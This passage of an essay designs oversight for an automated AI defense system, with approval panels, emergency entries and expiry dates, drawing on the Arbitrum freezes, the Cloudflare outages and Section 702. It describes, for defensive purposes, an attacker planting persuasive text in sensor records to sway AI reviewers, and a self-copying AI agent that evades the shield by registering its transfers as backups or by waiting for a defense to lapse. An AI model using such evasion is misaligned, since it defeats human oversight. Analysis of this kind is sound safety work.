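A shield's founders could test their approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones. One might have a trigger that fires during ordinary backups. If the panel approves it, the founders have found a weakness, and someone outside the panel makes sure the entry never reaches the shield. This directly measures the share of flaws missed, which the arithmetic assumed to be 20%, but it is slow because a precise estimate takes many tests. A panel that caught all of 10 planted flaws could still, at 95% confidence, be missing as many as 26%.

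### AI reviewers

A panel could add AI reviewers cheaply, and they would read every line of a proposal, but they might provide fewer independent judgments than their number suggests. If all five seats went to copies of one model that always reached the same answer, the panel would pass 20% of bad proposals, about 30 times as many as a panel of five independent approvers that required four votes. Real copies sometimes disagree, but chance variation between them is a poor substitute for different knowledge.

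The problem is worse if the reviewers also share a model with the AI that drafted the proposal. The drafter overlooked that hospitals register their backups late, and the reviewers may overlook it for the same reason. They are least reliable on the flaws that the drafter is most likely to leave in. An attacker who finds wording that persuades the model could hide it in the sensor records and influence both the draft and every review of it. A reviewer model from another company would help, though it may have learned from much of the same material and would still be reading the same file.

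AI reviewers also need to see raw evidence before they see the proposer's explanation. A plausible explanation can mislead them, as it misled Anthropic's monitor.

The safest rule is to let an AI object but not approve. If an AI reviewer finds a case in which the trigger would fire wrongly, a person has to answer the objection in writing before the panel votes. If it finds nothing, the proposal still needs the same number of human votes. An AI that makes many poor objections will waste the panel's time, and people may start to dismiss all of its objections, so the panel should track how many turn out to be right. IPCO has taken a similar position for its own work. It is exploring AI tools but intends to keep a human involved and not to hand its decisions to the tools.

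### What a human approver has to understand

Keeping people on the panel achieves little if they don't understand what they sign. Approvers of entry 41 don't need to read its code, but they should know what the sensors measure, which situations nobody has tested, and the worst the shield could do while following the entry exactly. At full deployment, the worst case is isolating 144 centers in a day. Approvers also need to know who would suffer and how to stop it.

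Judges rarely have the technical background to assess a proposed addition. In Britain, the judicial commissioners at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) can discuss an application with a Technology Advisory Panel of experts from universities, government and industry, but the judge makes the decision. An AI defense system could divide the roles the same way, provided that the advisers don't work for the proposers.

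Approvers must also be able to get the evidence. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal, and the government released the documents in September 2024. A shield's approvers can't wait that long for the raw records behind a proposal. It would be better for an expansion to fail automatically if the operators withhold anything the panel asks for.

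Approvers also need enough time to review each addition. IPCO expected about 4% less funding in 2025–26 while demand for its work was rising, and it had already cut the number of judges and the days they work. A shield's approvers can spend days on each addition if they receive about one a month, but not if the operators start sending them every small correction.

Each approver should write down a view before the group discusses the proposal, because people who hear a confident colleague first tend to repeat that colleague's mistakes. British law requires written reasons for refusing a warrant. Written reasons for approving an addition to an AI defense system's library are at least as important, since they record which harm the approvers knew about and accepted.

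To check whether approvers understand an entry, the verifier could give them ten short scenarios before the vote and ask in which ones the shield would act. One might involve a registered backup, another an agent that copies itself but never runs the copy, and a third an attack at a fourth center while three are already offline. Approvers who get several wrong don't yet know what they would be authorizing. They may need more time with the proposal, or the drafters may need to write a simpler trigger.

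## Adding a response during an attack

Suppose entry 41 has been in the library for three months when a new AI agent starts spreading between data centers. It registers each transfer as a backup before copying itself, and because entry 41 ignores registered transfers, the shield does nothing. At noon the agent is in two centers. If that number doubles every three hours, the agent will be in all 200 by about eight the next morning.

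An ordinary review takes weeks. An emergency addition is an entry that the approvers admit by a faster procedure while an attack is under way. Adding a suitable entry quickly could limit the attack's spread, because the agent would have reached only about three centers after two hours, compared with 32 after 12 hours.

Proposers will also want to use the faster procedure for changes that are merely overdue. A network of 200 data centers is under some kind of attack nearly all the time, so they will usually have an excuse. An attacker who wanted a dangerous entry in the library could also exploit the procedure by starting a small attack and waiting for frightened approvers to add the entry.

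### When a fast route helps

People can still order individual actions that aren't in the library. If the agent moved to a new center once a day, the staff on duty could deal with each center by hand without a new entry. But if it reached all 200 centers in four minutes, no panel could meet in time, and only an entry already in the library would help.

An emergency addition is useful when an attack lasts for hours or days but each step is too fast for people to counter. Approvers can therefore turn down a request if staff could do the same thing by hand until an ordinary review is finished, which is true of many requests.

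### A procedure for emergency additions

The operators may ask for the fast route, but an approver on call should decide whether to open it. The approver should examine raw records of the attack and confirm that neither existing entries nor people can contain it, and that waiting would do serious harm. Opening the route only for one named attack stops the operators from using it for other changes.

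Admitting the entry should still take four of the panel's five votes, even if urgency shortens the debate. This requires being able to reach enough approvers quickly. If each is reachable within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least four will be reachable in only 74% of emergencies. Giving each approver a deputy who is just as easy to reach raises this to 98.5%.

In the example, the operators propose entry 42: where two sensors have found the agent, the shield may hold that center's outgoing registered transfers for up to six hours. Hospitals keep access to their records, and a mistake delays some backups. Long silent running, formal proofs and attacks by outside testers can wait for the full review. The verifier should never skip these checks:

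- Replay a recent week of ordinary traffic and see when the trigger fires.
- Work out the harm if all the evidence for the trigger is false and the entry fires everywhere it can.
- Switch the entry off halfway through its action and confirm that everything returns to normal.
- Check the new entry against each existing one. With 41 entries in the library, that means 41 pairs.
- Run it at one center for 10 minutes before activating it at the others.

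The same checks apply to anything the operators change to make room for the entry, such as a sensor setting. If the tools are ready in advance, software can do most of this within an hour or two.

Emergency entries also need tighter limits than ordinary ones. They should apply only to centers that are under attack or directly threatened, and should allow only actions whose direct effects people can reverse, which rules out erasing machines. They should never allow changes to the approval rules, the records or the off switch.

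A timer that the shield can't change should remove Entry 42 from the library after 24 hours. All five approvers, including any who missed the vote, and every affected center should hear about the entry as soon as it takes effect. Any one of them should be able to suspend it.

Nobody should be able to renew the entry without a full review, and adding the same response under a new number should count as renewal. The review can start on the first day, but it will often take longer than 24 hours. If the attack is still going on, the staff will then have to hold transfers by hand until the review is finished, and some copies of the agent will get through. This is a real drawback, but the alternative is to let tired people extend the entry every night, and after a month nobody would still think of it as temporary.

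### A function used once

In April 2026, the security council of Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, added a response for a single use. Thieves had taken about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether, Ethereum's currency, and some of the money had reached an Arbitrum address. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* put that amount at 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million.

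Normally only someone with an address's private key can move its money. The council bypassed this requirement by changing the Inbox contract, a program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. As the council explained in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it added a function that could send a transaction as if it came from someone else's address. It used the function to move the thieves' ether to a holding address, then restored the original contract.

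All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so either every step took effect or none did, and nobody else had a chance to use the function. Arbitrum contributors had prepared the code and the council checked it before signing, so at least the people who wrote the code were not the ones who approved it.

The council gave the time as 11:26 p.m. Eastern on April 21, but it probably meant April 20. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives 11:26 p.m. on April 20, and Arbitrum announced the freeze late that night. Outlets give different dates because it was already 3:26 a.m. on April 21 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

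### Who could authorize it

Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token govern the network through Arbitrum DAO and elect the council's 12 members. An emergency action needs nine votes, and the freeze received exactly nine, according to council member Griff Green, quoted in ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council* describes the members' job as addressing risks to the Arbitrum ecosystem through emergency and non-emergency actions, but the DAO's constitution allows emergency actions only in security emergencies, such as a critical vulnerability that could compromise one of the DAO's chains. According to *Security Council Members*, the members' duties include being available in an emergency, taking part in drills and publishing a report on what they did.

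The theft was a doubtful fit for that mandate, because the thieves had exploited a bridge (software that moves tokens between blockchains) rather than a flaw in Arbitrum itself. In ZippFeed's summary of an interview, Green defended the freeze by calling the theft an existential threat to finance on blockchains. That may be true, but if "emergency" covers threats to an entire industry, the word does little to limit the council.

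### The argument over the precedent

Supporters on Arbitrum's forum argued that the thieves would have moved the money before token holders could vote. One supporter, Robby Greenfield, cited the lending service Aave, which suffered from the same theft and could not adjust its risk settings before the damage spread. Another commenter thought the council had made a sensible compromise, because it took one narrow action, disclosed it and let token holders decide whether to release the money. Green said the council members had debated for "countless hours."

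Greenfield supported the freeze but worried about the power it relied on. The function could impersonate any address, and nothing in the code limited it to recovering stolen money. The council removed the function but kept the authority to create another, and he asked what would stop it from doing so for some other purpose.

Other commenters wanted a published policy stating which conditions justify bypassing a vote and who may request a bypass. They also asked about the authorities' role. Arbitrum had acknowledged receiving information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, but that did not settle whether an agency had asked for the freeze.

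Both sides have a point, because the transaction was narrow even though the approvers had broad authority to make it. The operators of a shield can avoid granting such broad authority by limiting the emergency procedure. If their approvers could add any action in an emergency, the short time that entry 42 lasted would be little indication of what they might add next time.

### What happened to the money

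The council had left the ether where only token holders could release it. The holders approved sending it to a relief effort for victims of the theft, but a court order would probably block the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*.

The order came from several families whom nobody had considered when the council voted. They held unpaid court judgments against North Korea for terrorism, worth more than $877 million before interest, according to Unchained. Public reports had blamed the theft on North Korean hackers, so the families argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property and that they could collect it. On May 1 they obtained an order restraining the DAO from moving it. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, served the notice on the DAO in its forum, under *[Constitutional] AIP*, the proposal to release the ether.

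Aave LLC asked the court to lift the restraint, but Judge Margaret Garnett modified it instead. Token holders could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave without violating the order, but Aave LLC agreed that the restraint would also bind it after the transfer, according to index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*. The ruling did not decide whether the families can ultimately collect the money, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

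A response that lasted for one transaction led to months of dispute. Removing an entry ends the shield's permission to act on it, but the operators still have to deal with whatever the shield did while the entry was active.

### The second freeze

Greenfield had asked about reuse, and it happened within seven months. On October 30, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), the council added the same function again, used it on money stolen from Binance and removed it. It moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB. In *Masks Off* (2026), Torpey put their value at about $30 million. The purpose was again to recover stolen money, so this was not the abuse that critics feared, but it shows how easily a one-time measure becomes a standard response.

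The October response was also quicker. In April the theft happened over a weekend and the council acted on Monday night. In October it acted at 8:08 a.m. Hong Kong time, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), about four hours after the main theft began. Having done it before probably helped, although the size of the theft, $6.3 billion, was also a reason to hurry.

Two companies that issue digital dollars were faster still because they already had the power to freeze them. Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). This supports approving a response in advance when people can foresee the need for it.

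A standing power also needs a written rule for when to use it. Torpey notes that earlier in the year Circle's chief executive had said the company would not freeze tokens without a court order or direction from law enforcement. Amanda Fischer of the campaign group Better Markets complained that such companies freeze money when it suits them and only sometimes insist on a court order.

A shield's approvers should decide what to do about an emergency response soon after its first use. If they expect to need it again, they can put it through a full review and give it proper limits. Arbitrum's two freezes were 192 days apart, almost four times the roughly 49 days an ordinary vote takes.

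Releasing the second batch of money has been much slower than freezing it. Binance asked for the release on November 5 and expected a week of discussion, a week for an informal poll, two weeks for the binding vote and about 18 more days before the transfer. By December 2, the vote had 160.6 million ARB in favor, above the 150 million quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). It was due to close two days later. The transfer also needs another temporary change to the Inbox contract and must comply with any court orders.

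Freezing quickly and releasing slowly works for stolen money, because the owner mostly loses time. A shield that worked this way would be dangerous, because a hospital cut off from its records may suffer more harm every hour. Entry 41's timer therefore restores the links by default.

### Other emergency powers

Arbitrum's council took at least two other emergency actions in 2026. A notice dated May 24, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes a check that blocked one specific command that would have caused harm if it had passed through the bridge. The council left the permanent repair to a later upgrade and, because the change was small, didn't ask for an outside audit.

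On October 2 the council acted again because AI tools were helping attackers write more sophisticated programs to disrupt the Arbitrum network. It stopped developers from activating new Stylus programs by raising the cost to an impossible level, according to *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026). Existing programs kept running, but the council set no date for lifting the block.

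The same day, it installed an automatic guard that resembles a library entry. If the network's system for settling disputes accepts two contradictory answers as valid, the guard holds back transfers to Ethereum until the council fixes the problem. Outside auditors had already reviewed the guard, and a separate contract can pause it but do nothing else. An emergency vote can therefore install code that was written and reviewed beforehand. A shield's operators could likewise draft and test responses in advance but leave them inactive, as long as they count each one as a power the shield could soon have.

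ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, gives its emergency council much less power. The council is expected to act in a few situations listed in ENS's *Security Council* "or similar cases," mainly to stop harmful proposals that have already passed. It cannot propose or amend anything, so it could not have created a function to freeze stolen ether.

Even the power to cancel proposals can be dangerous. ENS acknowledges that anyone who took over the council could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council's power. But after two years, anyone can remove that power without the council's consent. An emergency entry likewise needs a timer that removes it without the consent of the people who added it.

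### A hurried side change

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, was hurrying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall examined the first 128 kilobytes of each request. Engineers were raising that limit to one megabyte to protect more customers, and they released the change in stages.

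During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Nobody needed the tool just then, and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off. They sent this second change through a channel that updates the whole network within seconds instead of in stages.

The first failures began at 08:47 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). Within a minute, the change had reached every server and many websites were returning error messages. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic recovered a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves.

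The engineers had been careful with the change they considered risky, but they turned off an idle tool quickly because they considered that harmless. Fixing the React flaw was urgent, but turning off the tool was not. Since the alerts took only three minutes, a five-minute trial on 1% of servers would probably have revealed the problem while affecting about 0.3% of traffic.

Something similar could easily happen with entry 42. While testing it, the operators might find that an old sensor sends confusing reports, and switch that sensor off everywhere. If entry 41 needs reports from two sensors, switching one off could disable entry 41 at many centers without anyone noticing. The operators might spend two hours checking entry 42 without checking the change to the sensor.

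Cloudflare already knew that the instant channel was dangerous. On November 18, an automatic update to its bot detection system had gone to the entire network at once. The software could not read the new data, and websites failed for about two hours and 10 minutes. The company had started work on releasing such changes gradually but had not finished by December 5.

### Off switches

For the December change, Cloudflare used its "killswitch," which quickly disables a firewall rule that misbehaves. Staff had used it several times before, and on December 5 they followed the written procedure. But the rule behind the testing tool had an unusual action, to "execute" another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of that type.

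The switch correctly skipped the rule. An older version of Cloudflare's software then looked for the results of the rules it hadn't run, found nothing and failed. The error had been in the code for years. A newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, kept working.

Switching off an entry in a shield's library could break things in the same way, so the verifier's test of the stop control should cover every type of entry and the routines and sensors that several entries share. The drafters of entry 41, for example, should decide in advance what it does if it is waiting for output from a routine that someone has switched off.

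Whether to switch an entry off everywhere at once depends on whether it is causing harm. If it is wrongly disconnecting hospitals, a gradual shutdown would leave some of them cut off for longer. The operators can switch off a harmless entry, such as Cloudflare's testing tool, at one site first and watch the effects.

People also have to be able to reach the switch. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept its engineers from using some of the tools they needed. The November failure also disabled the check that customers had to pass to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, so many couldn't change their settings. A shield's approvers should therefore be able to confer, vote and switch entries off without relying on any data center the shield can isolate.

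### Repairs that need checking too

Cloudflare announced on May 1, 2026 that it had completed the repairs that would have prevented both outages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), most internal settings now reach the network in stages, and software reverses a change if it detects trouble. If a server receives data it cannot read, it keeps using the last good version. If there isn't one, the service either continues with fewer features or stops, depending on what engineers decided in advance.

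The company also created backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services during an outage. More than 200 people practiced using them on April 7.

Deciding whether to carry on or stop when software fails is harder for a shield than for most of Cloudflare's services. If entry 41's software fails, leaving a center's links open is safest for the hospital, but an attacker might break the software deliberately to keep them open. Going back to the last good version avoids part of this problem, unless the attacker can make that version fail too.

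One of the repairs caused another outage before the work was finished. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and when they wanted to remove them, staff did part of the work by hand. Engineers wrote an automatic task to replace this risky manual step. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion. Because of a mistake in the request, the server returned all the customers' addresses, and the task began deleting them.

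The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Websites and services that used those addresses became unreachable. Many customers could restore their own addresses, but Cloudflare took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the first deletions, to repair the rest. The damage would have been worse if the task had deleted everything at once instead of working through the list.

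Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task that made deletions on its own. It planned to add a safeguard that automatically stops changes when they happen too quickly or affect too much of the network.

The automatic removal of emergency entries needs this kind of safeguard because it closely resembles the task that failed in February. If a mistake made it treat all 42 entries as expired, it would switch off the entire shield during an attack. The verifier should test the removal task with an empty request and a wrong clock. The task should stop and alert a person before removing any entry that the approvers did not mark as temporary.

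## Expiry dates and renewal

In the example, the emergency entry leaves the library after 24 hours, while entry 41, an ordinary one, leaves after 12 months unless the approvers renew it. Lawyers call this kind of provision a sunset clause. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, reports that English parliaments used them by 1500. Legislatures now often attach them to emergency powers, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether they work.

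### What an expiry date changes

An entry with an expiry date leaves the library on that date unless somebody persuades the approvers to keep it, so nobody has to propose removing it and persuade them to agree.

Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains why expiry dates matter in American law. A president can veto a bill that repeals a permanent power, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to take the power back. A temporary power ends unless Congress renews it, so there is no repeal bill for the president to veto. Congress can also offer to renew a narrower version, which leaves the president to accept the limits or lose the whole power. Lauenroth expects officials who face a renewal vote to use the power more carefully and disclose more about it.

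The change is just as large on the five-member panel, which needs four votes to act. Suppose an entry has become harmful and each approver independently has an 80% chance of noticing. Removing a permanent entry requires somebody to raise the matter and at least four approvers to notice the harm. The chance that at least four notice is 74%. An entry that is about to expire stays only if at least four approvers fail to notice, so the harmful entry's chance of surviving falls from 26% to about 0.7%.

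Expiry dates also remove some good entries. If the panel renews good entries at the same 92% rate at which it passes good proposals, each has only a 43% chance of getting through ten renewals in a row. The owner of a lapsed entry can propose it again with better evidence, but the shield can't use it in the meantime. This is one reason power companies evaluate their automatic schemes every five years instead of giving them expiry dates.

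### The record of emergency law

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates in American counterterrorism law do the opposite of what their supporters want. Supporters expect Congress to reconsider a harsh law once the crisis atmosphere has passed. In Berman's view, they misjudge how the world will have changed by then and underestimate how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. The expiry date also makes the law easier to pass, because it reassures the legislators who worry most about civil liberties. If Congress then renews the law without correcting its flaws, the expiry date has helped to entrench them.

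The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, fits this description. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed the act several times after very limited evaluation, as Molloy and colleagues recount. They also cite an international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

British debates on renewing counter-terrorism powers were often short or poorly attended. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes a 2003 House of Lords debate on whether to keep a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Four Lords spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal. In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the law behind control orders, which restricted what suspects could do and whom they could meet. In 2016, a committee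 spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend a similar later law for another five years.

Members also complained that they had little information. Richard Arkless, who sat on that 2016 committee, had expected to hear how the measures had worked over the previous five years, but did not. Berman found that Congress also relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because it failed to ask for more.

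Some of these powers may have deserved to continue, but a debate of four speeches was too short for anyone to learn whether they did.

A shield's approvers would face much the same pressures. Everyone will blame them if they let entry 41 lapse and an agent spreads the next week, but the harm from renewing a bad entry may come years later, at one hospital, after all five have left the panel. The operators will also control most of the information, as the government does in counterterrorism.

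Expiry dates seem to work better where less is at stake. Under a 2003 Australian law, regulations and similar instruments expire after ten years unless the law exempts them or someone defers the date. Molloy and colleagues report that a review found the arrangement effective overall. But few people fear that an old regulation's expiry will allow a terrorist attack, so this success may not carry over to an AI defense system.

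### Section 702

Section 702, whose certifications the American surveillance court reviews, lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. Its predecessor was a 180-day act that Congress passed in August 2007. That act lapsed in February 2008, and five months later Congress replaced it with Section 702, which also had an expiry date.

Congress set a new expiry date each time it renewed Section 702, and made most of its changes to the law at those renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Some of the changes were restrictions, such as the 2017 renewal act's limits on the FBI's searches of the collected data. The 2024 act added more checks on those searches and banned collecting messages that only mention a target.

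But the 2024 act also let the agencies collect information about the international drug trade and required more kinds of companies to help them. Himes (2026), in *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, counts more than 50 reforms in the act that protect Americans or improve the FBI's compliance. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the act vastly expanded the law's potential reach. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the bill did both, and a legislator who wanted to keep the existing power had to vote to expand it.

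Congress also had growing trouble meeting its own deadlines. In December 2023, it used the annual defense bill to extend the law by four months. It next renewed the law for two years, in the early hours after the April 2024 deadline. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, lawmakers who wanted the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages held out overnight, and Congress settled for only ten more days. Congress later moved the date to June 12. ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026) reports on a last attempt to postpone the deadline again.

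This time the law lapsed. Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The lapse supports Lauenroth's point that inaction can end a power that the president wants to keep. But the law lapsed when it did because of a dispute over an appointment, not because Congress had reviewed how well the surveillance worked.

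The surveillance continued after the law expired because the court had approved another year of it in March 2026, and existing orders stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law expired.

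Supporters want to restore the law before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put it in the defense bill again. Twenty-seven groups objected in a letter, announced on November 12 in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026). The groups expect the next Congress to be more willing to add a warrant requirement. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a December 4 article.

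According to the same article, the FBI's own count of its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Lauenroth's theory predicts this of an agency that has to ask for its power again, but other pressures on the FBI could also explain it. Goitein warns that the bureau doesn't track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

### Better reviews

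Defenders of sunset clauses say critics expect the wrong thing from them. Human Rights First's *Myth v Fact Sunsets in AUMFs*, on authorizations to use military force, distinguishes a sunset from a repeal. A sunset makes Congress and the government re-examine a law and, if necessary, refine it. Finn similarly argues that how often laws expire is a poor measure of sunset clauses, because a good review may rightly end in renewal.

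Lauenroth also answers the charge that expiry dates help legislators go too far. Expiry dates often appear in harsh laws, but those laws might have passed without them. This is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the votes of 2001 without them. Britain's Parliament took about four days to pass its 2020 coronavirus law, which had a two-year expiry date, but frightened legislators might have passed a permanent law just as fast.

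Both sides want a proper review, which narrows their disagreement. In *Approach with Caution*, Molloy (2021) warns that without one, sunset clauses can help transfer emergency powers to governments instead of limiting them. Molloy and colleagues therefore propose that a law set the conditions for its own review. For instance, it could require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before the vote.

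Reports alone are not enough for reviewing the entries in a defense system's library. The British government reported on the coronavirus law every two months, but the country's equality commission complained that the reports gave minimal detail and left out how the powers affected people's rights. Parliament had 90 minutes for the first six-monthly debate. A reviewer of library entries would need access to the raw records and the freedom to choose which questions to ask.

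Molloy and colleagues also want clearer drafting. Part of Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law was due to expire on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006, a date nobody can work out without the parliamentary calendar. A library entry should have an exact expiry date and time that software can read.

### How large the library becomes

Founders can estimate how many entries a library will eventually hold from three numbers. Let *a* be the number of entries added each year, *T* the length of a term in years, and *r* the share of entries that the approvers renew each time. If the library holds *L* entries with evenly spread dates, L/T of them come up for renewal each year, and the approvers let a share 1 − r of those lapse. The library stops growing when lapses equal additions:

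L(1 − r)/T = a, so L = aT/(1 − r)

The shield in the example adds 12 entries a year. If each entry has a two-year term and the approvers renew 90% of them, the library settles at 12 × 2/0.1 = 240 entries. If they renew only half, it settles at 48. If no entries lapse, the library never stops growing.

The number of renewals per year is L/T, or a/(1 − r), which is 120 in the first case and 24 in the second. If each review takes the panel two days, 120 renewals would take 240 working days and leave almost no time for new proposals. The verifier would also have to check more pairs for clashes, with 28,680 pairs for 240 entries compared with 1,128 for 48.

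Overworked approvers may then renew entries without reading them. If that raises the renewal rate from 90% to 95%, the library settles at 480 entries and the workload doubles to 240 renewals a year. A similar burden helped end some sunset reviews of American state agencies. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 12 states had given up these reviews, partly because they took too much time and money and partly because of lobbying.

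The library takes a long time to reach its final size if the renewal rate is high. Suppose its 40 original entries also get two-year terms. At 90% renewal, it would hold about 122 entries after ten years and still be growing, compared with 160 entries if nothing lapsed. At 50%, it would reach 44 after two years and change little after that.

The formula also implies that a "temporary" entry lasts T/(1 − r) years on average. For a two-year term, that is 20 years at 90% renewal and four years at 50%. As a partial defense against the problem Berman describes, approvers whose panel usually renews nine entries in ten should ask, when they vote on a two-year entry, whether they would accept it for 20 years.

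Shorter terms shrink the library less than the formula suggests, because approvers will probably renew a larger share of entries when less time has passed. Suppose they would renew 90% after one year and 81% after two. Switching from two-year to one-year terms would then nearly double the renewal decisions, from 63 to 120 a year, but only shrink the library from about 126 entries to 120. The main benefit of one-year terms is that bad entries are reviewed sooner, so they make most sense for entries that could do serious damage.

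The number of entries doesn't measure how powerful each one is. Operators could halve the number by merging entries in pairs, and the shield could still do everything it did before.

### Terms that depend on the possible harm

The founders could decide how long each authorization lasts based on the worst plausible outcome of a mistake. This illustration divides the 12 yearly additions into three groups and uses guesses for the renewal rates.

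| Worst plausible outcome | Term | Added each year | Share renewed | Settled size | Renewals each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, such as a delayed backup | 3 years | 4 | 75% | 48 | 16 |
| A temporary outage, as with entry 41 | 1 year | 6 | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Lasting damage, such as erased data | 6 months | 2 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | | 62 | 32 |

The panel would make 32 renewal decisions a year, half of them on the 14 entries that could do the most harm. Relabeling would be a risk here too, since an entry moved to a milder group would have a longer term before it expired.

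If the term is short, the approvers may have learned very little by the time it ends. Even a year without a wrongful disconnection at any of the 200 centers can't rule out a real rate of one a year across all of them.

### Evidence for a renewal

The owner of an entry should have to show that it still belongs in the library, using evidence from the current term. For entry 41, this would include every time the shield used it, what happened to patients and customers, and every attack in which it should have fired but didn't. The verifier should replay recent attacks and recent ordinary traffic, because the original records may no longer resemble either. The owner should also explain whether a patch or a milder entry could now do the same job.

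An entry that has never been used is the hardest to judge. Attackers may be avoiding data centers because they know about it, or they may have stopped using the kind of attack it counters. The approvers can't tell which from the lack of use, so they should base their decision on a new test against the methods attackers use now. If the entry fails, they shouldn't keep it just because it has done no harm.

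An independent reviewer should collect this evidence and send a report to the approvers and the affected centers at least 60 days before the vote. Molloy and colleagues ask how democratic a review by an outside expert would be. A shield can avoid most of that problem if the reviewer only reports the evidence and the approvers, who represent the affected groups, make the decision.

Renewal should need the same four votes as the original approval. If no report arrives, the panel should not be able to renew the entry. Otherwise, the operators could avoid scrutiny by delaying the records.

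### One entry at a time

The approvers should vote on each entry separately. If the operators submit 30 renewals as a package, an approver who objects to one has to reject the other 29 to stop it. Renewals also shouldn't be part of a budget or contract that the panel cannot reasonably refuse. The 27 groups object to putting Section 702 in the defense bill for the same reason.

A renewal should keep an entry as it is or make it narrower. If the operators want a 60-minute limit in the next term, that is an expansion and needs its own proposal and vote. Otherwise approvers could face the choice Congress had in 2024, when a single vote both renewed an existing power and created a new one.

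The founders should set in advance the period in which each vote takes place. Supporters of Section 702 are trying to renew it before a less friendly Congress takes over, and a shield's operators could do the same if they were allowed to move a vote up to a sympathetic panel's last week.

Spreading out the expiry dates makes separate votes practical. With 62 entries on the terms in the table, the panel would have fewer than three renewals a month. If all the entries expired on December 31, the panel would probably renew them in bulk. Entries that depend on each other still need a joint review, even if each gets its own vote. Entry 41's drafters relied on entry 12 to suspend stolen accounts in milder cases. If entry 12 lapses, the shield might cut off a whole center where suspending one account used to be enough.

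### If the approvers cannot meet

An entry should normally lapse if the approvers fail to vote on renewing it. If it continued automatically, anyone who wanted to keep it could do so by preventing the approvers from meeting.

If entry 41 lapses, the shield can still help protect the data centers by watching for the entry's trigger and alerting a person, who can order the same block by hand. This would be too slow only for attacks that spread within minutes. Section 702 has a similar fallback. Once the last court order expires, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, rather than one approval for the whole program, and each order must be based on probable cause.

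For the few entries that have to act that fast, the founders could allow one extension of up to 14 days. It would apply only if the approvers and their deputies couldn't vote because of illness, a disaster or an attack on their communications. It should never apply after they have met and failed to agree, and it should not be repeatable. Congress's ten-day extension in April 2026 was a different case, because its members could meet but couldn't agree. A series of such extensions can keep a power in force indefinitely without a review.

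If the approvers scheduled the vote for 30 days before the expiry date, they would rarely need even this extension, because they could miss a meeting and still have time for another.

### An attacker who waits for a lapse

Attackers can use an entry's expiry date to predict when a defense may disappear. An AI agent could stay inactive in a data center until the day after the entry expires, however long that takes.

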